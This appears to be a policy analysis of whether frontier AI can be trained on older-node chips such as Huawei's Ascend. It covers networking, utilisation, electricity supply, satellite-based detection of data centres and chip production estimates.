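In April 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that China already has enough computing power to build frontier AI. AI is a parallel problem, he said, so "why can't they just put 4x, 10x, as many chips together because energy's free?" Huang has a commercial interest in this argument, since he has lobbied Washington to let Nvidia sell more chips to China.

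In ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, Nick Corvino imagines two countries that each have 2 million H100-equivalents. One has about 1.55 million chips, many of them modern and tightly connected. The other has about 7 million, mostly old or designed for inference. Corvino concludes that only the first can train the next generation of frontier models, because number formats, memory bandwidth and network bandwidth limit the second.

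The example makes Huang's position look weaker than it is. The second country's best chips are scattered across several clusters, and much of the rest is repurposed general hardware. A government that wanted to train one large model could instead build a single cluster of identical older-node accelerators.

Number formats affect training, but they don't limit how many chips developers can connect. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) lists 16-bit formats and 8-bit integers for the Ascend 910, but no FP8. In it, Huawei argues that 8-bit integers can be as efficient as FP8. That may be true for inference, but training uses gradients, which vary so widely in size that evenly spaced integers represent them poorly. The doubled penalty for training without FP8 therefore applies to the Ascend 910, though not to the Ascend 950. Corvino says developers are now training new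 models in FP4, but IFP had found no evidence of this at the frontier a few months earlier.

Corvino acknowledges that his point about memory bandwidth applies mainly to inference. When a model generates text, the chip reads billions of parameters and does only a little arithmetic with each, whereas in training it uses each parameter on many tokens at once. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports Huawei simulations in which arithmetic usually limited training and memory access limited inference. The 910C also has more memory bandwidth relative to its peak BF16 speed than Blackwell. By Corvino's bandwidth figures, it can read 4.1 bytes per thousand FLOP, compared with 3.2 for Blackwell.

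Corvino's strongest point is about network bandwidth, because splitting a model across more chips increases the traffic between them. The point applies especially to Ascend chips in ordinary servers. Blablová and Rahman put the bandwidth of PCIe 4.0, the standard link used with the 910C, at 64 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for Nvidia's NVLink. Huawei has since built faster networks to address this limit.

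Huang also claimed that China makes 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips. Corvino rightly objects that such figures include chips for cars and washing machines, which are no use for training. Training depends on the supply of AI accelerators, and China makes far fewer of those.

### Huawei's larger networks

Nvidia and Huawei both build scale-up domains, groups of chips joined by their fastest network. Huawei's are much larger. The table gives Epoch AI's figures for how fast one chip can send data within its domain.

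| Domain | Chips | Sending rate per chip, TB/s | Links | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | Copper | Shipping |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Copper | Second half of 2026 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | Optical | Shipping |
| Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD | 8,192 | 1.0 | Optical | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 SuperPoD | 15,488 | 1.1 | Optical | Late 2027 |

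A slower chip produces results more slowly, so it needs less bandwidth to send them. Relative to BF16 speed, a chip in a CloudMatrix has about 1.4 times the link bandwidth of a Blackwell chip in an NVL72, and it can reach five times as many other chips at that rate. Data leaving an Nvidia rack travels over a separate network at only 100 gigabytes per second per chip, a ninth of the rate inside the rack. Much of Corvino's objection therefore doesn't apply to Huawei's design, at least for groups of up to 384 chips.

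Training one model across many slower chips takes extra hardware and power. Copper works only over short distances, so Huawei needs optical links to connect racks. The CloudMatrix has 18 optical transceivers per accelerator, which contribute to its energy penalty of at least 2.3. At the same ratio, a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would have 900,000 transceivers, any of which can fail. Epoch AI expects such systems to break down more often than a 72-chip rack.

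The larger domains also have uneven bandwidth. In a CloudMatrix, all the chips can send at full speed at the same time. Huawei can't maintain this for 8,192 chips, so it connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Traffic between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. The 1.0 terabytes per second in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and the data may arrive more slowly. Huawei has not published the bandwidth between distant parts of the system, which would show how serious the problem is.

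Uneven bandwidth is manageable if the software keeps the heaviest traffic local. A developer could use tensor parallelism within a rack, use pipeline parallelism between racks and exchange gradients between groups of racks. Traffic from expert parallelism is harder to keep local because a token may be routed to experts anywhere in the system. *Pangu Ultra MoE* describes a partial solution in which chips first copy tokens between servers in bulk, then distribute them among the experts within each server. For a model that uses eight experts per token, with the experts divided into four groups, this cuts the traffic between servers from eight units to three.

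Even a SuperPoD is small compared with the clusters Huawei would need to match. A Blackwell chip has about 4.5 times the FP8 rate of an Ascend 950DT, so matching 20,000 Blackwell chips at equal utilisation would take about 90,000 Ascends, or 11 SuperPoDs. Data passing between SuperPoDs would have to cross slower links than data moving within one.

### Training runs on Ascend chips

Reports about training on Ascend often fail to distinguish pretraining from post-training. In pretraining, a model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and this stage has traditionally used most of the computation. Post-training adapts the pretrained model to follow instructions or solve particular kinds of problems. Successful post-training shows that the software can update a large model, but it's a much weaker test than pretraining of whether thousands of chips can work together for months.

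| Model | Parameters | Ascend chips | Stage | Utilisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra | 135 billion | 8,192 | Pretraining | Over 52% | Huawei paper |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | 718 billion, 39 billion active | About 6,000 | Pretraining | 30% | Huawei paper |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion, 40 billion active | Disputed | Pretraining | None reported | Unconfirmed reports |
| DeepSeek R2 | Not reported | Not reported | Training failed | – | Second-hand account |
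| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | At least 1,000 | Post-training | None reported | Local government post |

The Pangu papers are the best evidence, although Huawei wrote them and wants to sell the chips. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra on 13.2 trillion tokens, which works out at about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the size of the hypothetical run in the first section. It reached about 43% utilisation after tuning how it split the model across chips, and more than 52% after further changes, such as combining communication and arithmetic into single operations.

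Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently. Huawei began at 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and reached 30% on about 6,000. The next table shows the cumulative gain over the baseline after each improvement.

| Improvement | Gain in utilisation over the baseline |
|---|---|
| Better use of limited memory | 16% |
| Sending data during calculation | 29% |
| Less waiting for the host processors | 49% |
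| Combined operations | 59% |

The biggest single gain came from the host processors, the ordinary CPUs that send instructions to the accelerators. Huawei also simulated about 10,000 model designs and chose one that suited the Ascend. For a smaller model, *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that similar methods raised utilisation by a relative 35%. Huawei spread that model's experts over fewer groups of chips to reduce traffic.

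The 30% utilisation figure is probably generous compared with figures for other models. Pangu Ultra MoE processed 1.46 million tokens per second, which is about 57 trillion FLOP/s per chip at six FLOP per active parameter per token. Published BF16 or FP16 peaks for the 910B range from 295 trillion FLOP/s in *Ascend to Science* (2026) to 376 trillion in Blablová and Rahman's table, which puts utilisation at 15–19%. Huawei may have included the attention calculations, which relate tokens to one another and which the six-FLOP rule omits. These can be a large part of the work, and in *ForgeTrain* (2026) they account for 26.5% of the FLOP for a small model trained on Ascend.

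The evidence on GLM-5, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in February 2026, is much weaker. Intelligibberish's *GLM-5* (2026) says that Z.ai trained the model on 100,000 Ascend 910Bs. A Hugging Face article, *GLM-5*, attributes to Reuters the claim that the model was trained entirely on Ascend chips, but Digital Applied notes that Z.ai had confirmed only that it could run on them. The confusion may come from a company statement about using domestic chips "for inference", which two commenters in an online forum, cherryteastain and erwald, interpreted in opposite ways.

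The claimed number of chips, 100,000, is also surprising. GLM-5 has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. At 30% utilisation, 100,000 Ascend 910Bs would have finished in a week. That many chips would also have been half of the 200,000 910Bs that Huawei reportedly made in 2024. None of this rules out the claim that GLM-5 was trained on 100,000 chips, but the claim shouldn't count as evidence that Ascend clusters of that size work.

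According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Without details of the cluster or the faults, we can't tell whether the chips, the network or the software caused the failure.

By June 2026, a team from Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions had post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to a Shenzhen government social media post cited in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. At 16 bytes each, these need about 26 terabytes, a fifth of the memory on 1,000 chips. Post-training a model this large is an advance over running finished models, but it could have succeeded even at very low chip utilisation.

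Smaller projects show that much of the difficulty is in the software. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on Ascend, whose developers had to rebuild the code for attention and for running the experts because the originals depended on GPU software. According to *MindVL* (2025), simply adapting code written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, is expensive and makes the code run slower. Blablová and Rahman write that developers often find CANN, Huawei's equivalent, unstable and poorly documented.

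### How much utilisation is lost

Pangu Ultra MoE and Beam can be roughly compared because both use only some of their parameters for each token. Counting six FLOP per active parameter per token, utilisation is 15–19% for Pangu on Ascends and 21% for Beam on B300s. The Ascends therefore need 1.1 to 1.4 times as much peak computing capacity for the same work. The comparison covers only one pair of models, from different developers, and another Nvidia run could have much higher utilisation than Beam.

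Immature software could slow training by a factor of up to about 1.6, the gap between Huawei's first attempt at Pangu Ultra MoE and its tuned version. Both used the same chips, so the process node does not explain this loss. Tests on single chips suggest a smaller gap. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which the H100 reached 70–75% of its theoretical peak on matrix multiplication. They estimate that the 910C reaches about 80% of its own peak, based on a DeepSeek result that put it at 60% of the H100's performance. But they apply that 60% to the H100's theoretical peak. Applying it to the H100's measured speed puts the 910C at 56–60% of its peak, which is lower than the H100's share by a factor of about 1.25.

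An older process lowers utilisation mainly because each chip is slower, so a run needs more chips. The 10% loss on Aurora implies a factor of 1.1. Including the extra interruptions from the example with five times as many chips, the factor is about 1.3.

| Cause | Extra peak capacity needed |
|---|---|
| Immature software | 1.0–1.6× |
| More chips in the run | 1.1–1.3× |
| Both | 1.1–2.1× |

A company with Huawei's engineers could probably stay in the lower half of the total range, while a developer new to the hardware should expect the upper half or a failed run like DeepSeek's. The software loss should shrink as more developers use the chips, but the loss from needing more chips will last as long as older nodes produce slower chips. That second loss could exceed 1.3 in a frontier run, because matching 20,000 Blackwells would take about 90,000 chips and the larger of the two Pangu runs used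 only 8,192.

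## Electricity for the same training run on older hardware

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4. Doing that much computation in 100 days would take about 145,000 Nvidia H100s, if each has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and achieves 40% of it. The run would use about three times as much electricity on 7nm-class hardware as on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and about seven times as much on 14nm-class hardware. China's grid could easily supply any of these amounts, but a small country or a private group would find it much harder to get that much electricity.

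### Inputs for the 100-day run

The calculation uses the CloudMatrix 384 for the 7nm class and Nvidia's V100 as a stand-in for the 14nm class. IT power is the electricity the computing hardware uses, including host processors and network switches but not cooling.

| Input | Blackwell class | 7nm class | 14nm class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | V100 |
| Number format | BF16 | BF16 | FP16 |
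| Peak per chip, trillion FLOP/s | 2,500 | 780 | 125 |
| IT power per chip, watts | 2,014 | 1,456 | 522 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Site overhead | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

For the first two systems, the power per chip is the system's total power divided by its number of chips. The V100 figure is the chip's 300 watts multiplied by 1.74, the factor that Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses for servers without detailed power data. The lower utilisation for older hardware assumes an experienced team. A less experienced team might get 20% utilisation, which would raise the number of chips needed, the power and the energy by half.

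Epoch AI assumes that a site's peak power is 1.2 times its IT power for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 times for other operators. The midpoint is 1.3. Average overhead is lower than peak because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The calculation also assumes that every chip draws its full rated power throughout, so the energy totals are probably somewhat high.

The 7nm run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, so the cluster has to sustain 5.8 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s. At 30% utilisation, that takes 247,000 chips with a combined peak of 1.93 × 10^20 FLOP/s. The chips draw 360 MW and the whole site draws 468 MW, so the site uses 1,120 GWh over the 2,400-hour run.

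| Result | Blackwell class | 7nm class | 14nm class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 58,000 | 247,000 | 1,540,000 |
| IT power, MW | 117 | 360 | 806 |
| Site power, MW | 152 | 468 | 1,047 |
| Energy, GWh | 364 | 1,120 | 2,510 |
| Bill at $56 per MWh | $20 million | $63 million | $141 million |
| Bill at $100 per MWh | $36 million | $112 million | $251 million |

Tom's Hardware reported the lower price for some Chinese regions in 2025, and Ho and colleagues used the higher price, 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, for the H100. The run takes 3.1 times as much energy on 7nm chips as on Blackwell chips, but a developer using 7nm chips at the lower price would pay only 1.7 times as much for electricity as one using Blackwell chips at the higher price. Either bill is small compared with the cost of 145,000 H100s, which would be more than $4 billion at $30,000 each.

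A real H100 cluster provides a check on these totals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100-class chips and required 300 MW in March 2025, or 1,500 watts per chip. At that rate, 145,000 chips would draw 217 MW and use about 520 GWh in 100 days. This falls between the Blackwell and 7nm results, as expected for a chip one generation older than Blackwell.

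The 14nm result is much further from any existing system. Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the leading AI supercomputer in early 2019, had 27,648 V100s, and the run would take 56 times as many.

The comparison favours the older chips because it assumes 16-bit formats throughout. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). Switching to FP8 would halve the Blackwell figures, to 29,000 chips and 58 MW of IT power, if utilisation stayed at 40%. The CloudMatrix and the V100 don't support FP8, so their energy penalties would double, to about 6 and 14 times Blackwell's energy use. Huawei's Ascend 950 does support FP8, and the run would take about 260 MW of IT power on it, 4.4 times as much as on Blackwell. This estimate uses the rating of the Atlas 350 card and the same server factor.

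### A run ten times larger

No one has published an estimate of how much computation the closed frontier models of 2026 took to train, so a run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP only illustrates what a larger model might need. With the same inputs and the same 100 days, every total is ten times as large.

| Result | Blackwell class | 7nm class | 14nm class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 580,000 | 2.5 million | 15 million |
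| IT power, GW | 1.2 | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| Site power, GW | 1.5 | 4.7 | 10.5 |
| Energy, TWh | 3.6 | 11.2 | 25.1 |
| Bill at $56 per MWh | $204 million | $629 million | $1.4 billion |
| Bill at $100 per MWh | $364 million | $1.1 billion | $2.5 billion |

Colossus 2, xAI's newer data centre in Memphis, could nearly complete the Blackwell version of the run in the time allowed. It has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and would need around 130 days at 40% utilisation.

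No site on record could power the 7nm run. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which Epoch AI expects to reach 2.3 GW of IT power in 2028. The 7nm run would need 1.6 times that, and probably more because 30% utilisation is optimistic for a single run on 2.5 million chips. A developer could split the run across several campuses, but would then have to send training updates over long distances.

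### Electricity supply in China

China generated 10.6 trillion kWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to The Straits Times' *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*. That is an average of about 1,200 GW. The 7nm site in the example would use 0.04% of it, and even the larger run on 14nm chips, which needs 10.5 GW, would use less than 1%.

Supply is also growing quickly. In 2025, China added more than three times France's generating capacity. It plans to add another 1,500 GW from 2026 to 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. Wind and solar farms produce only part of their rated output, but even if the new capacity averaged just 25% of its rated output, seven weeks of additions would cover those 10.5 GW. Electric cars, factories and buildings will also need some of the new supply.

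Much of the spare electricity is far from the large eastern cities. In 2021, the Chinese government named its policy of putting data centres in the rural west "Eastern Data Western Computing". Places such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have built a lot of wind and solar power, and at times generate more than they can use. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* says data centres could absorb the surplus. Training is well suited to such places because it doesn't have to give users immediate answers.

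Envision, a Chinese energy company, is building an 800 MW campus called Galaxy in Inner Mongolia for two unnamed internet companies. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* relays a SemiAnalysis report that Envision built the first 120 MW in less than a year, at a fifth of the cost of comparable American projects. The first two phases will use 240 MW. Envision's wind farms for these phases are rated at 420 MW, but local turbines average at most 40% of their rating, so wind can supply up to 168 MW, or about 70% of the electricity. Four-hour batteries cover short lulls, but the remaining electricity has to come from other sources. If Envision finishes all four phases by the end of 2027 as planned, the campus will have more than twice the IT power of the 7nm run.

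Tom's Hardware contrasts the Chinese price of $56 per MWh with $90.70 in 2022, but the $56 price applies only to some regions, while the 2022 figure is a national average. The average price may have fallen by less than these figures suggest.

Some data centres pay even less. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using domestic chips. Those using foreign chips did not qualify. If such a subsidy halved the $56 price, the 7nm run would cost the developer about $31 million in electricity, less than the Blackwell run at $100 per MWh. Local government would pay the other half, and the run would still use 1,120 GWh.

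China has too few chips to use this electricity. Tom's Hardware concludes that the country can build a 1 GW data centre much faster than it can make enough chips to use that much power. According to TechNode (2026), DeepSeek wants to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a site in Inner Mongolia that could eventually draw around a gigawatt, a similar scale to the 7nm run, but the schedule depends on Huawei's production. DeepSeek intends to use those chips for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

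### Grid connections in the United States

The United States also generates far more electricity than any of these runs would use, but it struggles to deliver several hundred megawatts to one place quickly. The Straits Times reports that the International Energy Agency estimates new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. American factories don't make enough transformers to meet demand, so developers rely on imports, some from China.

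OpenAI calls the difference in supply an "electron gap" and wants the federal government to speed up new generation. The company would benefit from faster permits, but the delays are real. President Trump signed an order in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres and their power supplies. States can still slow construction. In October 2026, Oregon's governor told state agencies to stop issuing environmental permits for new and expanded data centres, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon has more hyperscale data centers than all but one U.S. state* (2026). Oregon has the second-largest number of very large data centres of any state, and Umatilla County, which has the largest concentration of them in Oregon, has sued to restart the permits.

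Some companies avoid the wait by generating their own electricity. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* reports that xAI has installed about 1,300 MW of generating capacity for Colossus 2 and lists no grid supply for the site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 2025 and estimates that the site had 946 MW of IT power by June 2026, 16 months later. A new transmission line takes much longer. But gas turbines have become scarce too, and the shortage has pushed some delivery estimates to 2030.

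Energy efficiency therefore matters more to American developers than to Chinese ones. On a fixed power connection, an American developer gets about 2.3 times as much peak BF16 computing from Blackwell chips as from a CloudMatrix, so using older chips would waste power, the resource that is hardest to expand. A Chinese developer who has older chips and spare electricity loses little by running them.

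### Smaller states and private groups

The 7nm run's 468 MW load would be noticeable on a smaller state's grid. For 100 days, the run would draw more than half as much power as the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 MW. The larger 7nm run would draw nearly six times as much as the city.

Some smaller states can already power loads of the first size. Epoch AI estimates that a site in Malaysia, DayOne Nusajaya, had 280,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing to power, it would have about 240 MW of IT power. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by 2028. These examples suggest that a willing government with foreign investors can find several hundred megawatts, and perhaps more than a gigawatt in a rich energy exporter. They don't show that a state could do so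 alone. A state outside a hardware-licensing regime might lose the partners that finance the site and supply its turbines, transformers and chips.

Whether a private group could get this much power depends on whether a government protects it. xAI built Colossus 2 openly, and Epoch AI estimates its capital cost at $35.8 billion. A group without a state's permission would have to find a grid connection or fuel for hundreds of megawatts without alerting the utility, the gas supplier or the local authorities. A smaller load would be easier to explain. With 10 MW of IT power, 7nm hardware at 30% utilisation could do about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is slightly more than Huawei used to train Pangu Ultra, but only 3% of the computation in the Grok 4 example.

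### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest known sites with older-node chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the campus has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s and uses 170 MW of IT power. Its computing capacity is about 7% of Colossus 2's.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Ascend 910C and 910B | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
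| Computing, H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power, MW | 170 | 946 |
| H100-equivalents per MW | 476 | 1,175 |
| Estimated capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |

Colossus 2 has 2.5 times as much computing capacity per megawatt as Horinger. This closely matches the CloudMatrix's energy penalty but isn't independent evidence for it, because the ratio largely follows from the chips' specifications. Epoch AI did not meter either site. For Horinger, it estimated the number of chips from the site's estimated power and the chips' known efficiency. Dividing the 170 MW by the estimated 113,000 chips gives about 1,500 watts per chip, almost the same as in a CloudMatrix.

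The comparison also uses 8-bit peak rates, although the 910C has no native FP8, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. If Colossus 2 trained in FP8 and Horinger in BF16, Colossus 2 would have about five times as much computing per megawatt.

The capital costs are even weaker evidence, because Epoch AI estimates them by multiplying IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, regardless of country or chip. The $6.4 billion figure is 170 MW at that rate. Huawei's estimated cost per H100-equivalent is 2.5 times xAI's only because the power figures differ. Huawei's actual spending could be very different, especially if it builds as cheaply as Envision.

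If Huawei could link buildings in two separate zones into one cluster, the whole of Horinger could do about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days at 30% utilisation in BF16. That is a little under half of the compute in the Grok 4 example.

Epoch AI expects a new building at the site to open in February 2028 with Ascend 950-generation chips. It would add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 274 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Measured by peak 8-bit rates, the existing buildings provide 476 per megawatt, and Colossus 2 provides 4.3 times as many as the new building would. The comparison favors the 910C chips in the existing buildings because Epoch AI counts their 8-bit integer rate, which is of little use in training. The 910C's dies also came mostly from TSMC, so the new building's lower figure may be a better guide to what a foundry like SMIC can supply.

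### How satellite images give the power and the chips

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and a large data centre has to remove that heat with equipment outside the building. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling equipment in satellite images, then measures the units and counts them and their fans. It has compared the dimensions and cooling capacity of hundreds of commercial products, so it can estimate how much heat each unit removes. The IT power is then

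IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons per minute, converts to about 212 MW.

The images of Horinger show three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, excluded the North zone because it has too few cooling towers for modern AI servers, which tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. They estimated that four buildings in the other zones could support 286 MW. On its site page, Epoch AI scales building capacity by the local rack occupancy rate, about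 76%, which gives 216 MW. Three of the four buildings were operating by August 2026 and account for the 170 MW.

Images also provide the evidence that they were operating. One shows what looks like water vapour above a cooling tower, and in others the fans have coloured "ghosts" that indicate movement. Xataka also reports that Epoch AI compared its power estimate with the capacity of the site's substation (304 MW) and backup generators (230 MW).

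Because the images can't show which chips are inside, Cottier and Bye inferred the mix from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Their 90% confidence interval for the computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

Power estimates are more precise, and Epoch AI thinks that 80% of them are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When Epoch AI's analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. But the method can still expose a large exaggeration. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had become the first gigawatt training cluster, and Epoch AI replied that the cooling equipment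 in place could support only about 350 MW.

### Hiding a large older-node site

Older chips make a training site harder to hide because they produce more heat for the same computation. If each cooling tower removes 30 MW of heat, as those in Omaha do, the Grok 4 example needs at least four towers on Blackwell chips, 12 on 7nm chips and 27 on 14nm chips. A site with older chips also needs a larger substation and more backup generators, which are the other features Epoch AI looks for.

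However, Horinger is an easy case because Huawei announced the site, local authorities published its progress, and Epoch AI had sales estimates for the chips. Analysts usually learn about a data centre from news or company statements before they buy detailed images of it. Without those leads, they would have to search a whole country for the right kind of building. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database focuses on large sites and isn't meant to be complete, but its coverage still shows that public analysts can miss a lot of capacity even when most owners aren't hiding it.

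An operator who wanted to avoid detection could divide the hardware among smaller sites. Epoch AI finds sites below 100 MW harder to locate, and four 90 MW sites would provide the 360 MW for the 7nm run. However, training across long-distance links would probably lower utilisation. The operator could also put older chips in ordinary data centres at low density, so that no building had an unusual amount of cooling, but this would take many more buildings. Some designs hide the cooling equipment, such as Amazon's standard data centres, which have no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

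An inspector with only satellite images could find a site but could not tell whether its chips were licensed, or whether they were training a model or answering users' questions. A government with access to electricity records, thermal images or people on the ground would have a better chance. The operator of a 7nm site drawing several hundred megawatts might be able to hide what the computers are doing, but would have great difficulty hiding such a large data centre.

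## How many older-node chips can be made

A developer can make up for slow chips by using more of them, if manufacturers can produce enough. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, with a combined peak computing rate equal to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is about 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power.

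That is still enough for some large training runs. At 30% utilisation, the Grok 4 example needs about 193,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days. Huawei's 2026 output, excluding the Ascend 950PRs it designed for inference, is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough for two such runs at once. The run ten times larger would need almost four years of production at that rate.

### How Epoch AI counts Huawei's chips

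Epoch AI estimated how much of each kind of memory Huawei could obtain, matched each kind to the Ascend chip it fits, and calculated how many chips that memory would be enough for. The last column of the table is the number of chips multiplied by their peak rate relative to an H100, using FP8 rates for the 950 and 16-bit rates for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
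|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 339,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 910C estimate starts with the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese firms bought before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which gives 166 million gigabytes at 16 gigabytes per stack. It subtracts about 122 million gigabytes for the chips Huawei had already made, including those lost in packaging. The remaining 45 million gigabytes would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs after packaging losses. Smuggled HBM was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025, which left enough for another 150,000.

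Huawei's output is at most 6% of Nvidia's, even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. Epoch AI's total for Huawei also matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends. But half the chips in the estimate are 950PRs, and their number comes from a press report of Huawei's plans. If Huawei made only half as many 950PRs, its output would fall to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's. The smuggling figures are even less reliable, because Epoch AI inferred them from unusual revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory.

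Estimates of China's AI chip production differ even for 2025. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department said China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 for Huawei alone and called the 200,000 figure much too low. Its estimate includes chips with dies from TSMC, which may explain part of the difference.

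### Wafers and packaging

SemiAnalysis argues that SMIC has ample capacity for Huawei's chips. In September 2025 it forecast that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It called these numbers conservative.

A rough calculation supports this view. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s in Epoch AI's estimate need 2.14 million dies. If 37% of dies work, as in the middle case of the earlier yield table, each wafer provides 53 working dies. If another 20% are lost in packaging, Huawei needs about 4,200 wafers a month. If SMIC also had to make the larger dies for all 430,000 910Cs, the total would be about 10,000 wafers a month, or a fifth of its average capacity in 2026. Yields would have to be about a fifth of those assumed here before wafer supply limited production.

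SemiAnalysis goes too far, however, in claiming that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for millions of Ascend dies a month. A wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910C's size, so 20,000 wafers could provide at most 1.6 million dies with no defects. At the defect density used in the calculation above, they would provide about 300,000 a month, or 3.6 million a year.

Others are less confident about SMIC. The Hindustan Times says the company has limited capacity and is expanding slowly, because it has trouble getting advanced chipmaking tools. McGuire notes that the Ascend 950 has lower peak performance than the older 910C and suggests that Chinese factories may be struggling to make powerful chips in quantity.

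These views conflict less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis's total covers all of SMIC's 7nm-class lines, while the Ascend 950 needs N+3, the newest of these processes. Phone processors and Cambricon's AI chips also compete for the wafers. SemiAnalysis says SMIC gives Ascend a fairly small share because small phone dies are better business. A government that prioritized training over phones could change that allocation, and Huawei is also building its own factories.

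Packaging capacity could still limit Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limit and notes that its projections from Chinese-made HBM are upper bounds if packaging or processor dies run short first. Chinese companies such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of packaging experience, but large accelerators with several dies and memory stacks are much harder to assemble than ordinary chips.

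### The memory bottleneck

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis identify HBM as the bottleneck in 2026. The United States imposed export controls on HBM in a rule that took effect on 2 December 2024, but companies had until 31 December to comply with some parts, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. By SemiAnalysis's count, Samsung used the grace period to ship 7 million stacks to China, more than half of the eventual stockpile. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

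China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to replace foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM falls from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. The model also gives Huawei all the HBM from XMC, a much smaller producer.

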